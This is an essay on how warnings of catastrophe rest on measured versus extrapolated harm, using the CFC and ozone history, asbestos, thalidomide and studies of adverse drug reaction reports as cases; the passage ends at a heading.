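# Measured Harm and Extrapolated Harm as Evidence in Warnings of Catastrophe

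## What separates a warning based on measured harm from one based on extrapolation?

A warning of catastrophe is a public claim that a substance, technology or course of action will do grave damage unless people change what they are doing. Two kinds of evidence support such warnings. Measured harm, or observed harm, is damage of the kind the warning describes that someone has already counted or recorded, such as deaths among workers in a trade. Extrapolated harm is damage that people infer from a test, a smaller event, a trend or a mechanism, which is the chain of causes by which a hazard would produce harm. Nobody has yet observed extrapolated harm in the place or at the scale the warning describes.

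Warnings about asbestos, which the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traces to 1898, were based mainly on illness among workers. The 1974 warning that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in aerosol cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer began as a calculation. Arguments about AI use both kinds of evidence, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should draw on prediction as well as realised harm.

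Most real warnings combine measured and extrapolated harm. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that greenhouse gases are already causing significant harm, and listed measured effects such as rising temperatures, rising seas and extreme weather. It also relied on an extrapolation by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that losses will grow with every further increment of warming. Neither "measured" nor "speculative" describes the whole warning, so it is more useful to ask which parts of it have been measured.

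Whether a warning is based on measured or extrapolated harm depends on its claim as much as on its evidence. A count of cancers among a factory's workers is a direct measurement if the claim is that the factory harms them. If the claim is that the factory's product will harm the public, that harm has to be extrapolated from the same count.

### Five grades of evidence

Evidence can stand close to the predicted harm or a long way from it. The grades below run from the farthest to the nearest.

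1. Mechanism alone. Somebody has worked out how the harm would come about, and nobody has seen it happen. Example: mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made of molecules with the opposite handedness to those in nature, might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, according to the scientists whose fears Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, describe.
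2. Laboratory demonstration. Researchers have produced the harm, or a step towards it, on purpose in a stand-in such as a rat or a dish of cells. Example: radiofrequency radiation, the kind that mobile phones emit, changed genetic material in one type of laboratory test that Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite, and such changes often come before cancer.
3. Precursor. A smaller real event has occurred that appears to come from the same cause as the feared catastrophe. Example: in 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all internet-connected machines within a day, as Bommasani and colleagues recount.
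4. Harm measured in a smaller or more heavily exposed group. Example: a handful of men with reduced sperm counts were enough to bring prompt regulation of the pesticide DBCP, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*
5. Harm measured at the scale warned of. Example: outdoor air pollution caused an estimated 4.2 million premature deaths worldwide in 2016, a World Health Organization figure that appears in the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*.

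A higher grade does not automatically mean a higher probability. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive harm. Physicists had measured the separate steps that lead to the explosion, such as the splitting of the nucleus and the release of neutrons, before anyone built a bomb, but few mechanisms have parts so well measured. Mirror bacteria, for example, do not exist, so researchers can test only pieces of the argument that they would cause harm.

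Grade 4 also has a weakness, in that it favours rare and distinctive harms. The European Environment Agency sets DBCP beside vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics, and DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women. Between four and seven cases were enough for action on each, and the cancers that exposed DES and vinyl chloride were very rare. In an invented example, one exposure multiplies by 100 a cancer that normally affects one person in a million, causing 99 extra cases per million people. Another raises by half a disease that normally affects one person in 100, causing 5,000 extra cases per million. A doctor could notice the rare cancer after a few patients. The second exposure causes about fifty times as many extra cases, but they would probably pass unnoticed without a large statistical study.

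Even at grade 5, the top of the scale, "measured" harm involves some inference, though much less than at lower grades. Victims are seldom counted one by one. Death certificates almost never name outdoor air pollution as a cause, for example, so statisticians estimate the 4.2 million deaths by combining pollution levels with what studies show about their effect on death rates.

### Four kinds of extrapolation

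Below grade 5, a warning depends on reasoning from what people have observed to what the warning predicts. People commonly do this in four ways, each of which goes wrong differently.

Toxicologists mostly extrapolate from high exposure to low, or from one population to another, such as from rats to people or from workers to children. Several rules can fit the same data. Harm may fall in proportion to the dose, or it may vanish below some threshold, and a study of heavily exposed workers cannot show which rule is right. Extrapolation can therefore overstate or understate harm. For substances that harm the developing foetus, the European Environment Agency notes that the timing of the dose seems to matter more than its size, so a forecast that scales harm down with dose may understate the risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer body,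 separates extrapolation from measurement in the preamble to *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025). Its expert groups may estimate how cancer rises with exposure within the range of the data, but extending the curve to lower exposures, or from animals to people, is outside their role.

Extrapolating from a small event to a large one assumes that the cause works the same way at both scales and that nobody fixes the weakness in between. The second assumption held for the Morris worm. Its author had only wanted to count the machines on the network but could not stop the program after releasing it. Bommasani and colleagues add that better code could have let it run undetected for months, and that the security gaps it exposed persisted as the internet became a commercial network. If engineers had closed those gaps in 1989, the worm would have been a poor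 guide to later damage, even though the evidence at the time of the attack would have been the same.

A third method extends a trend into the future, where small differences in assumptions produce very large differences in the result. Something that doubles every year for ten years grows about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but only 32-fold if growth stops after five years. Two forecasters with the same data can differ by that much without either having made a mistake. Understanding the mechanism behind the trend narrows the gap, which is one reason to trust the IPCC's projections more than a line drawn through past temperatures.

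A warning is hardest to assess when nobody has ever seen the mechanism do harm. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) traces the mirror-bacteria warning to a December 2024 article in *Science*, in which an international group of scientists set out the risk of infection in people, animals and plants. One could split the argument into five steps: somebody builds such a bacterium, it escapes, it finds food, it evades immune defences, and it spreads. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. A moderate disagreement about each step therefore becomes a tenfold disagreement about the probability of catastrophe. Sceptics could also underestimate the total risk this way, because the calculation covers only one route to disaster and any other route adds to the total.

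### Hazard and risk, prevention and precaution

Some disputes about warnings arise because one side is talking about hazard and the other about risk. IARC defines a cancer hazard as an agent capable of causing cancer, and a cancer risk as the probability that cancer will occur at a given level of exposure. Similarly, a sharp knife is the same hazard in a locked drawer as on a playground, but the risk is greater on the playground. To reflect this distinction, IARC replaced "evaluation of carcinogenic risks" in its programme's title with "identification of carcinogenic hazards" in 2019. The OECD adds that an estimate of risk must also account for vulnerability, because the same exposure may hurt one person more than another.

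A warning can combine a measured hazard with an extrapolated risk. For example, an expert group may have shown beyond serious doubt that a chemical causes cancer in people, but a newspaper's forecast of how many people the chemical will kill may still be guesswork.

The legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer draws a similar distinction in *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, between prevention, which deals with certain risk, and precaution, which requires only a suspected risk. The best-known statement of precaution, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, bars states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. The European Environment Agency classes the removal of asbestos dust after 1930 as prevention, since the harm was known by then. It classes the European Union's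 1999 ban on antibiotics as growth promoters in animal feed as precaution, because scientists had thought since 1965 that the practice was likely to breed resistance in people but could not put a probability on it.

A danger that calls for precaution can become one that calls for prevention while governments wait. The European Environment Agency holds that governments could have taken precautionary action on smoking in the 1950s and 1960s, but that by the 1990s they could only prevent known harm. Roughly, precaution applies to grades 1 to 3 and prevention to grade 5. At grade 4, prevention applies to the group in which somebody has counted the harm, and precaution applies to everyone else. The OECD quotes the European Commission's view that it is difficult to draw a sharp line between the two because science always involves some doubt.

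Precaution also requires some minimum of evidence. According to the OECD, it must start from a scientific examination and is not meant for imaginary risks. The International Court of Justice, in an opinion published by the United Nations, set the threshold at "plausible indications of potential risks" and held that a state that disregards them fails in its duty of care. The Court also said that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies where no harm has yet occurred but a risk of it exists.

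### How to score a warning

Finding out how often warnings prove right requires sorting them by outcome, and there are four possibilities. A warning is vindicated if the predicted harm later occurred or accepted evidence established it. It is a false alarm if people now know, with good confidence, that the predicted harm was not real. It is averted if people acted on it, so that the harm had no chance to appear in full. It is undecided if there is not yet enough evidence to judge.

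"False positive" and "false negative" only partly match these outcomes. In the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a false negative is a case where an early warning existed and nobody took preventive action, and a false positive is one where a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later proved unnecessary. Used this way, both terms are judgements of the response. (In laboratory testing they are judgements of the test, so a false positive is an alarming result for a harmless substance.) A false alarm that every regulator ignored is therefore not a false positive in the regulatory sense, which is why Hansen and Tickner set aside the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

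They also require at least "high confidence" in the evidence of no harm before they call a danger unreal. On the scale they borrow from the IPCC, high confidence begins at 67%. They classify cases with uncertain or disputed data as "the jury is still out". This strict standard guards against the common mistake of treating "no evidence of harm" as "evidence of no harm", which people make even when nobody has done the relevant research.

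A base rate is the share of warnings in a defined group that were vindicated. Suppose a historian collects 100 warnings and finds 30 vindicated, 10 false alarms, 20 averted and 40 undecided. The success rate is 75% among the 40 warnings that were either vindicated or false alarms. But the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 30%, if every averted and undecided warning was mistaken, to 90%, if every one was correct. That range is so wide that the 75% figure means little by itself.

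The historian also cannot simply drop those 60 and hope that the rest are typical. When a warning succeeds, people act and the harm stays small, so the warning tends not to be counted as vindicated. This makes warnings look worse than they were. False alarms tend to remain undecided, because a few sick people can establish a harm, while showing its absence may take decades of study. Hansen and Tickner report that IARC had placed only one substance in its class "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Leaving false alarms undecided makes warnings look better than they were. It is not obvious which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies by field.

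The verdict on a warning can also change with time. Early critics of railways and steam power predicted disaster. The OECD remarks that they seemed largely wrong a hundred years later, but that this is far less obvious after two hundred years, with the climate warming. The critics' specific predictions about health and safety did fail. The count of failed warnings therefore depends on whether we judge them by those predictions or by their broader fear of large, unforeseeable consequences.

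### An invented example

Suppose a factory starts making a solvent and lets its waste run into the river that supplies a town of 200,000 people. Critics warn that the solvent will cause liver cancer in the town.

In year 1 they have only a chemist's argument that the liver should break the solvent down into a compound that damages DNA, which is grade 1. In year 5 toxicologists give large doses to 50 rats, and 12 develop liver tumours, compared with 2 of 50 rats that received none. This raises the warning to grade 2. In year 11 a valve fails, a day's worth of solvent gets into the water, and 40 people go to hospital with inflamed livers and recover. This looks like a precursor, which is grade 3, though inflammation is not cancer and the two may have different causes.

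In year 18 a doctor reviews the records of 800 long-serving workers and finds 12 liver cancers, where national rates predict 2. The harm to the workers has now been measured, while the evidence of harm to the town is at grade 4. The critics can now put a number on their warning. Ten extra cancers among 800 workers is an extra risk of 1.25%. The townspeople take in about a hundredth of the workers' dose, so if harm is proportional to dose, their extra risk is 0.0125%, or 25 cases. If the solvent is harmless below some threshold that the town never reaches, there are no extra cases. The factory's managers favor the threshold explanation, and the workers' records don't rule it out.

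In year 30, the regional cancer registry reports 90 liver cancers in the town over the whole period, where comparable towns would have had about 60. The evidence has now reached grade 5 and vindicates the warning, but it comes late because cancer has a long latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of its harm. Closing the factory that day would not spare people whose disease is already developing. The European Environment Agency describes similar decades-long "pipelines" for asbestos and CFCs.

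Suppose instead that the town had switched to a clean reservoir in year 12, and that the registry in year 30 had found 61 cases. The critics would say that the switch had prevented many cancers, and the managers would say that the river water had never been dangerous. No one could tell from the town's own figures who was right. The workers' records would still show that the solvent causes cancer in people, but not whether it would have done so at the dose in the river.

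## How did the ozone warning move from calculation to measurement?

The CFC warning went from a calculation to a measured loss of ozone in about a decade, and scientists published estimates along the way. It began in June 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs, which seem to react with nothing.

CFCs do not burn, and they barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out of the air. Chemists had already measured the two commonest, CFC-11 and CFC-12, throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts that roughly matched everything industry had ever made. The gases were evidently piling up. Molina and Rowland followed them upwards:

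1. Over years, the gases drift into the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone.
2. At heights of 20 to 40 km they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that does not reach the air below. The light splits off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

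The chlorine atom is unchanged after step 4 and can return to step 3. Sometimes it reacts with methane instead and forms hydrochloric acid, which doesn't destroy ozone, but other reactions can release the chlorine again. One atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a magazine article critical of the campaign against CFCs.

If emissions stay constant, the quantity of a gas in the air settles at the yearly emission multiplied by the average lifetime of a molecule. In 1974 the air held about five years' production of CFCs. Molina and Rowland estimated lifetimes of 40 to 150 years. A lifetime of 50 years would mean ten times as much CFC in the air as in 1974, and 150 years would mean thirty times as much. Their paper compared CFCs with a fleet of high-flying aircraft, which would emit nitric oxide, another gas that destroys ozone. At 1972 production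 rates, CFCs would eventually supply about as many chlorine atoms as the fleet would supply molecules of nitric oxide. Other scientists expected such a fleet to cut ozone by 6%. The paper gave no percentage for the ozone loss from CFCs, but Rowland and Molina later predicted a decline of 7–13% over the next hundred years, according to Reason.

Two of their remarks later proved very important. They said CFCs rise so slowly that any ozone loss would keep growing for a time after it was detected and might take decades to reverse. They also noted that they had considered only reactions between gases, because scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaves on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

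No one had yet observed any loss of ozone, so the warning was grade 1, based on mechanism alone. It was much better supported than most grade 1 warnings because chemists had measured many of the separate reactions in laboratories.

### Ten years of changing forecasts

The US National Academy of Sciences published two reports on the question in September 1976. *The 1976 Reports of the National Academy of Sciences* (Kaufman, 1977) summarises their projection that ozone would eventually fall by about 7% if emissions continued at the 1973 rate, with half of the loss occurring in roughly 50 years. The panel thought the 7% figure might be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, giving a range of about 2% to 21%.

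In 1979 a new panel more than doubled the estimate of ozone depletion, to 16.5%, with half of it due within 30 years. Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, notes that a British government report considered such estimates of doubtful significance because people understood so little. For its next report, *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), the National Research Council, the Academy's working arm, extended its study to take account of an international workshop whose range was 5–9%. By 1984 the Academy's range was down to 2–4%.

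*Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues in a 1985 international assessment, gives both of those ranges. It also traces the forecasts of one group at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Almost every year, the group recalculated the same case, which assumed steady emissions at the 1974 rate, using the best chemistry then available.

| Year of estimate | Eventual ozone loss, Academy reports | Eventual ozone loss, Livermore model |
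|---|---|---|
| 1975 | – | 14% |
| 1976 | 7% | – |
| 1977 | – | 7% |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 19% |
| 1981–82 | 5–9% (workshop range) | 5% |
| 1984 | 2–4% | 4% |
| 1985 | – | 7% |

From 1977 on, these swings in predicted ozone loss came mostly from new laboratory measurements of hydroxyl's reactions rather than chlorine's own. Hydroxyl, a fragment of the water molecule, frees chlorine from hydrochloric acid and binds nitrogen dioxide, so a small revision to the amount of hydroxyl in the model changed the prediction considerably.

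Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. In some models, ozone rose slightly when carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide and CFCs all increased together. A reader of the 1984 figures could reasonably have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

Johnston and colleagues divided the uncertainty into errors in the rates of reactions that the models included and errors from reactions that the models left out. Only the first kind can be calculated. In one such calculation, two NASA scientists ran a model 329 times, each time drawing the rates at random from their plausible ranges. For emissions at the 1985 rate, the average ozone loss was 6.2% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so a loss close to zero was quite possible.

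### What governments did before anyone had seen a loss

American regulators hesitated at first. In June 1975 a federal task force put off its decision until the Academy had reported. A month later the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) rejected a request for a ban from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, because it considered the evidence against CFCs insufficient. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, also records that in June Oregon banned CFCs in spray cans and Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols, announced that it would stop using CFCs.

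According to Kaufman, the Academy's 1976 committee estimated that each year without regulation would deplete ozone by about another 0.1%. The committee advised against immediate regulation because research already under way would resolve some of the doubts. It allowed no more than two years for this work, in effect accepting the risk of losing about 0.2% of the ozone layer to get better evidence.

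The agencies kept to that timetable. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out in October 1976. CPSC reversed its position and told its staff to prepare a ban, citing the risk of injury from ozone destruction. The three agencies issued their orders in March 1978, and the phase-out of most CFC sprays began that October.

CFC releases from American aerosols had already dropped from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, before the federal ban took effect, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Canada had announced its own restrictions in December 1976, and Sweden passed a ban in January 1978. *Fluorocarbons EIS*, the US government's environmental impact statement, estimated that American spray cans had produced only about 30% of the world's fluorocarbon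 emissions in 1973. The American ban did not affect refrigerators, foams, solvents or most other countries' aerosols.

All of these measures rested on a mechanism and laboratory chemistry, while measurements of ozone itself showed no loss. A 1981 industry paper in the records of UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, gives the trends that three research groups had calculated for 1970–79. They were increases of 0.8%, 1.7% and 1.0%, with margins of error of 1.35, 2.0 and 1.2 percentage points, so each range included zero. The Academy's 1976 forecast of a 3.5% loss in 50 years is about 0.7% per decade, slightly below the bottom of all three ranges, and a strict reader might have counted that against the theory. But the industry paper also describes newer calculations in which carbon dioxide and aircraft exhaust masked the effect of CFCs until after 2000, and on those figures nobody should have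 expected to see a loss yet.

UNEP's *An Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and Its Impact* (1981) called the detection of long-term changes in ozone the "ultimate test" of the theory.

### The hole over Halley Bay

The test result came from Halley Bay, a research station on the Antarctic coast that few modellers were watching. British scientists had measured ozone there since 1957. In May 1985, *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin) reported that the spring values had fallen considerably. Compared with 1957–73, the losses in 1980–84 ranged from 5% to 30% depending on the season. In *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, UKRI, Britain's national research funder, puts the ozone layer over Halley in 1984 at about two-thirds of its earlier thickness.

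Japan's Syowa station in Antarctica recorded unusually low ozone in October 1982. According to a World Meteorological Organization timeline, its scientists presented the reading at a symposium, but nobody recognised its importance until the following year. Satellite data later showed that the loss covered all of Antarctica.

No model had predicted anything like the losses at Halley. One of the more detailed models that Johnston and colleagues reviewed predicted a loss of 2–3% over the poles, about a tenth of the worst losses at Halley. Their assessment was nearly finished when the Halley results appeared, so they could do little more than recommend paying close attention to the results.

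The failure was partly geographical. Farman and colleagues pointed out that many forecasts came from models of a single column of air at 30° north, and that people had accepted the results by default as global estimates. The larger problem was surface chemistry, which Molina and Rowland had set aside in 1974.

Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrochloric acid and chlorine nitrate. They hardly react with each other as gases but react quickly on a solid surface, as chemists had seen on the walls of their laboratory equipment. Johnston and colleagues described the reaction and suggested that it might matter on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere, but nobody had measured it well enough to put it in a model.

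The Antarctic winter supplies the surfaces. The stratosphere there grows so cold that thin clouds form, and on their particles the two compounds turn into chlorine gas and nitric acid:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The nitric acid tends to stay in the particles, which removes the nitrogen compounds that would otherwise recapture the chlorine. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and ozone falls through September to a low in mid-October. It falls by about 0.6% a day, so fast that almost all of the chlorine must be in its active form.

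Even the 1974 cycle needed a change, because step 4 requires free oxygen atoms and there are few of them at the heights where the hole forms. Chemists found another route, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together and sunlight releases their chlorine.

### How scientists established the cause

Measuring the ozone loss did not explain it. Farman and colleagues suspected chlorine, but the reactions they proposed were between gases. In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, including Rowland, proposed a reaction on cloud particles in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* and showed that it could reproduce the observed losses.

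Scientists also proposed credible alternative explanations for the ozone loss. Bowman (1986) argued from satellite data that changes in stratospheric circulation had contributed, and pointed out that springtime ozone had declined in the northern hemisphere too. Another theory was that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone.

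The explanations made different predictions about the air inside the hole. If the solar theory was right, the air should have been rich in nitrogen oxides. If rising air had pushed the ozone aside, it should have carried gases up from the lower atmosphere. If chlorine was responsible, chlorine monoxide should have been plentiful where ozone was scarce. In August and September 1987, NASA flew instruments into the hole from southern Chile. They found little nitrogen oxide and no sign of the rising air, while chlorine monoxide rose steeply just where ozone dropped. Jones and Shanklin (1995), in *Continued decline of total ozone over Halley, Antarctica, since 1985*, treated the cause as settled, because theory, observation and laboratory work had together identified chlorine from CFCs as the dominant cause.

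### The treaties and the state of the evidence

Governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. It committed them to research and cooperation but did not require cuts in CFCs. At the time, the Academy's most recent forecast of ozone loss was also its lowest. Farman and colleagues had already found the loss over Halley, but their paper was not published until May.

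The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987, when the United States and 22 other countries agreed to reduce certain CFCs to 50% of their 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The Antarctic loss was well documented by then, but its cause was still in dispute. NASA's aircraft were in Chile when the delegates signed, and the first results from the flights came out two weeks later. The signatories therefore had a measured loss in one region, a strong suspicion about its cause, and only forecasts for the places where most people live.

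In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists convened by NASA, reported the results of reanalyzing satellite and ground station records. After allowing for natural cycles, the panel found that ozone between 30° and 64° north, a band that includes most of Europe and the United States, had fallen by 1.7–3.0% between 1969 and 1986. It also attributed the Antarctic hole mainly to man-made chlorine. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs.

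*A Hole in the Sky*, an encyclopedia article, cites a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figure that global ozone in 1997–2001 was about 3% lower than before 1980. By then the decline outside the polar regions had slowed, and forecasts made in 1994 had proved too pessimistic. In September 2025 the WMO reported that the 2024 Antarctic hole had been shallower than the 1990–2020 average. Based on a 2022 assessment, it expected ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The lifetimes that Molina and Rowland estimated for the gases would suggest a recovery about this slow.

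### What the calculation got right

The extrapolation correctly predicted that chlorine from CFCs would deplete ozone, but it was wrong about where the worst loss would occur, when it would come and how large it would be. The models put the greatest chemical damage near 40 km and projected modest losses spread over decades. But within ten years of the first warning, about a third of the springtime ozone over one part of Antarctica had disappeared, mostly at lower altitudes.

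The Academy's forecasts of the eventual worldwide loss are harder to score because they assumed that emissions would continue, and the Montreal Protocol ended that. Most of the loss they forecast counts as averted harm, but the basic claim that CFCs destroy ozone is vindicated. One published list of false alarms still includes it.

The 1976 panel was open about its uncertainty, and its range of 2% to 21% covers nearly every later estimate, but not the loss over Halley Bay. The range accounted for doubt about reactions the panel knew of, and the hole came from one the models lacked. Further research did not steadily make the forecasts more accurate. The Academy's estimate was at its lowest in 1984, when a third of the spring ozone over Halley was missing. An omitted reaction might instead have protected ozone, so the error could as easily have gone the other way.

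People worried about ozone loss because ozone blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Each step from ozone loss to cancer adds an estimate. The Los Angeles Times (1986) gave the usual rule of thumb that a 5% fall in ozone lets through about 10% more ultraviolet radiation. It also cited a 1982 Academy forecast of 12,000 to 30,000 additional skin cancers for every 1% of ozone lost. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected "some thousands of extra skin cancers" over the following 50 years, as children who had grown up under a thinner ozone layer aged.

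Both figures are extrapolations. Sunlight is well established as a cause of skin cancer, but a doctor cannot tell a tumour caused by ozone loss from one caused by years of sunbathing, and people's habits in the sun changed over the same decades. The largest measured ozone losses are also over Antarctica, where almost nobody lives. The evidence that CFCs destroy ozone reached grade 5 by 1988. The cancer hazard has also been measured, but the number of victims still has to be estimated with a model.

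## How often do warnings based on measured harm prove right?

Many warnings start when a doctor or an inspector notices what people who are already ill have in common. The best-known warning of this kind to be proved right was about tobacco, and the warnings about asbestos and thalidomide were also right. Britain took a century to act fully on asbestos, while the German maker of thalidomide withdrew the drug within days. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, warned of ozone loss before anyone could measure it.

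### Asbestos and thalidomide

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, described the "evil effects" of asbestos dust in her report for 1898, twenty years after commercial mining began. That year the factory inspectorate named asbestos as one of the four most serious workplace dusts, known to injure the lungs, according to Times Higher Education's *Hazards of unsettling the dust* (2001). In 1906 French inspectors reported 16 deaths at an asbestos textile factory in its first five years.

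Sixteen deaths are hard to interpret without knowing how many people worked there and how many would have died anyway. In 1930, Edward Merewether and Charles Price published better figures from a survey of 363 British asbestos workers. About a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Nobody with less than four years in the trade had the disease, while most of those with more than twenty did, a pattern that is hard to explain by anything except the dust. The survey probably understated the harm because it covered only people still at work, missing those who had died or left through illness.

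Regulations followed in 1931 but covered only some factory processes. Researchers tied asbestos firmly to lung cancer in 1955 and to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, in 1960. Britain banned the last type of asbestos still in general use in 1999. One victim, a surgeon, died of mesothelioma at 47. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, traces his illness to damaged pipe insulation in the tunnels under the London hospital where he had worked. In 2001 the European Environment Agency expected mesothelioma to kill many thousands more Europeans over the next 50 years.

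Historians disagree about how good the early evidence was. Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that opportunities to prevent asbestos disease had been "badly missed". *Too little too late*, a history of the 1931 regulations, argues that before the late 1920s there were only isolated references to the danger and no compelling medical evidence, and that people who see more in them are relying on hindsight. The 1898 warning proved right on either view. But a fair test of how far to trust such warnings would cover every dust inspectors complained about, including any that turned out to be harmless.

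Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors later gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told a meeting in Düsseldorf that he suspected the drug caused severe limb defects. The manufacturer withdrew it about a week later. In December the Australian obstetrician William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had multiple severe abnormalities, whereas about 1.5% of babies normally have a congenital abnormality of any kind. By then the drug had harmed some 10,000 children worldwide.

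In his one-paragraph letter, McBride did not say how many patients he had seen. As with DES and vinyl chloride, a few cases were enough because the injury was so rare. The injury also appeared within months of exposure, so mothers could still say what they had taken. Asbestos disease, by contrast, takes decades to appear, and doctors could easily mistake its lung symptoms for tuberculosis.

### What became of doctors' first reports

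People remember asbestos and thalidomide because the warnings came true, so these cases cannot show how often such warnings prove right. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, took a fairer sample by collecting, from the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals, the reports that seemed to be the first alert to a drug's side effect. Venning then checked textbooks, databases and government files to see whether each suspicion had been confirmed after 18 years.

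There were 52 first reports. Five were planned investigations, including one of paralytic polio after the Sabin vaccine, and all five held up. The other 47 were anecdotes, often about a single patient, and Venning sorted them by how convincing they had been when they appeared:

- In 14, the cause was hardly in doubt. Some patients collapsed immediately after a dose, for example, and others had damage at the spot where the drug was applied.
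- Another 14 offered good supporting evidence. In five of these the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again, which doctors call rechallenge. In eight, the reaction fitted what pharmacologists already knew. The last described five patients who had all taken degraded tetracycline, an antibiotic, and had all developed the same rare kidney disorder.
- The remaining 19 needed verification, and seven of them received it in the next 18 years.

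That makes 35 correct reports out of 47, or 74%. However, 28 of the 35 count as correct because Venning found the original argument convincing. Of the 19 reports judged on later evidence, only seven (37%) were correct.

Most of the other 12 are better described as undecided than as false alarms. Eight concerned rare conditions, mostly blood disorders, that nobody had reported again with the same drug. The original doctors may have been wrong, or the reaction may be too rare to have recurred. Four concerned common problems such as hair loss and miscarriage, which only a large study could have tied to a drug. Venning's worst case was that "about two-thirds" of the 19 doubtful reports were false.

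Even important suspicions took a long time to settle. One of the 1963 reports linked the contraceptive pill to heart attacks. The link took seven years to verify and 13 to win general acceptance. Another warning linked the antidepressant phenoxypropazine to liver damage. The drug came off the market because of the warning, so there were no new patients in whom to confirm it.

Regulators have reason to take anecdotes seriously. *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III* (Venning, 1983) reviewed 18 important drug reactions and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report. A companion paper, *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. IV*, found that the formal studies confirming these reactions were mostly case-control studies, which compare the past exposures of people who have a disease with those of people who do not.

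### Most suspicions never get checked

A later survey found much less confirmation. Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, collected 63 new suspicions that five medical journals had published in 1997 and looked for follow-up studies as of 2003. Of these suspicions, 52 (83%) had not been evaluated in detail, and controlled studies supported only three.

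Only 11 of the 63 suspected reactions were evaluated, and three of those were confirmed, a rate of 27%. Those 11 may not be typical. The rate across all 63 was 5%, but that mostly reflects how few were evaluated. Publishers of drug reference books listed suspected reactions without waiting for confirmation. The *Medicines Compendium*, a British collection of product information, added 15 of them, although only one had been confirmed.

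Researchers now also search for side effects in large databases of reports from doctors and patients. The usual method, disproportionality analysis, compares shares of reports. If hair loss makes up 3% of reports about one drug and 1% of reports about other drugs, the drug gets a signal for hair loss. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) traced 56 new signals involving 24 drugs and found no study confirming any of them. One signal was a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, but a study that followed patients found no association with adverse birth outcomes.

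These signals are weaker evidence than they seem, because the databases do not record how many people took each drug. A newspaper story about hair loss could also triple the reports of it, even if no more people were losing hair. Loke and colleagues describe two tests of the method against better evidence, with conflicting results. In one, signals for 125 side effects of six drugs agreed only weakly with systematic reviews. In the other, signals for 15 drug reactions agreed well with observational studies, but the researchers had chosen reactions that were already well established.

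Hospitals can examine individual patients more closely. In *Unknown adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reports in a hospital setting*, doctors followed up 295 pairings of a drug with a reaction not previously known for it. Further tests strengthened the suspicion in 54 cases and ruled it out in 13, a ratio of about four to one in favour of the warnings. The suspicion did not change in the other 228 cases, and ruling out another illness in one patient does not prove that the drug causes the reaction in general.

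### How a real illness can support a false warning

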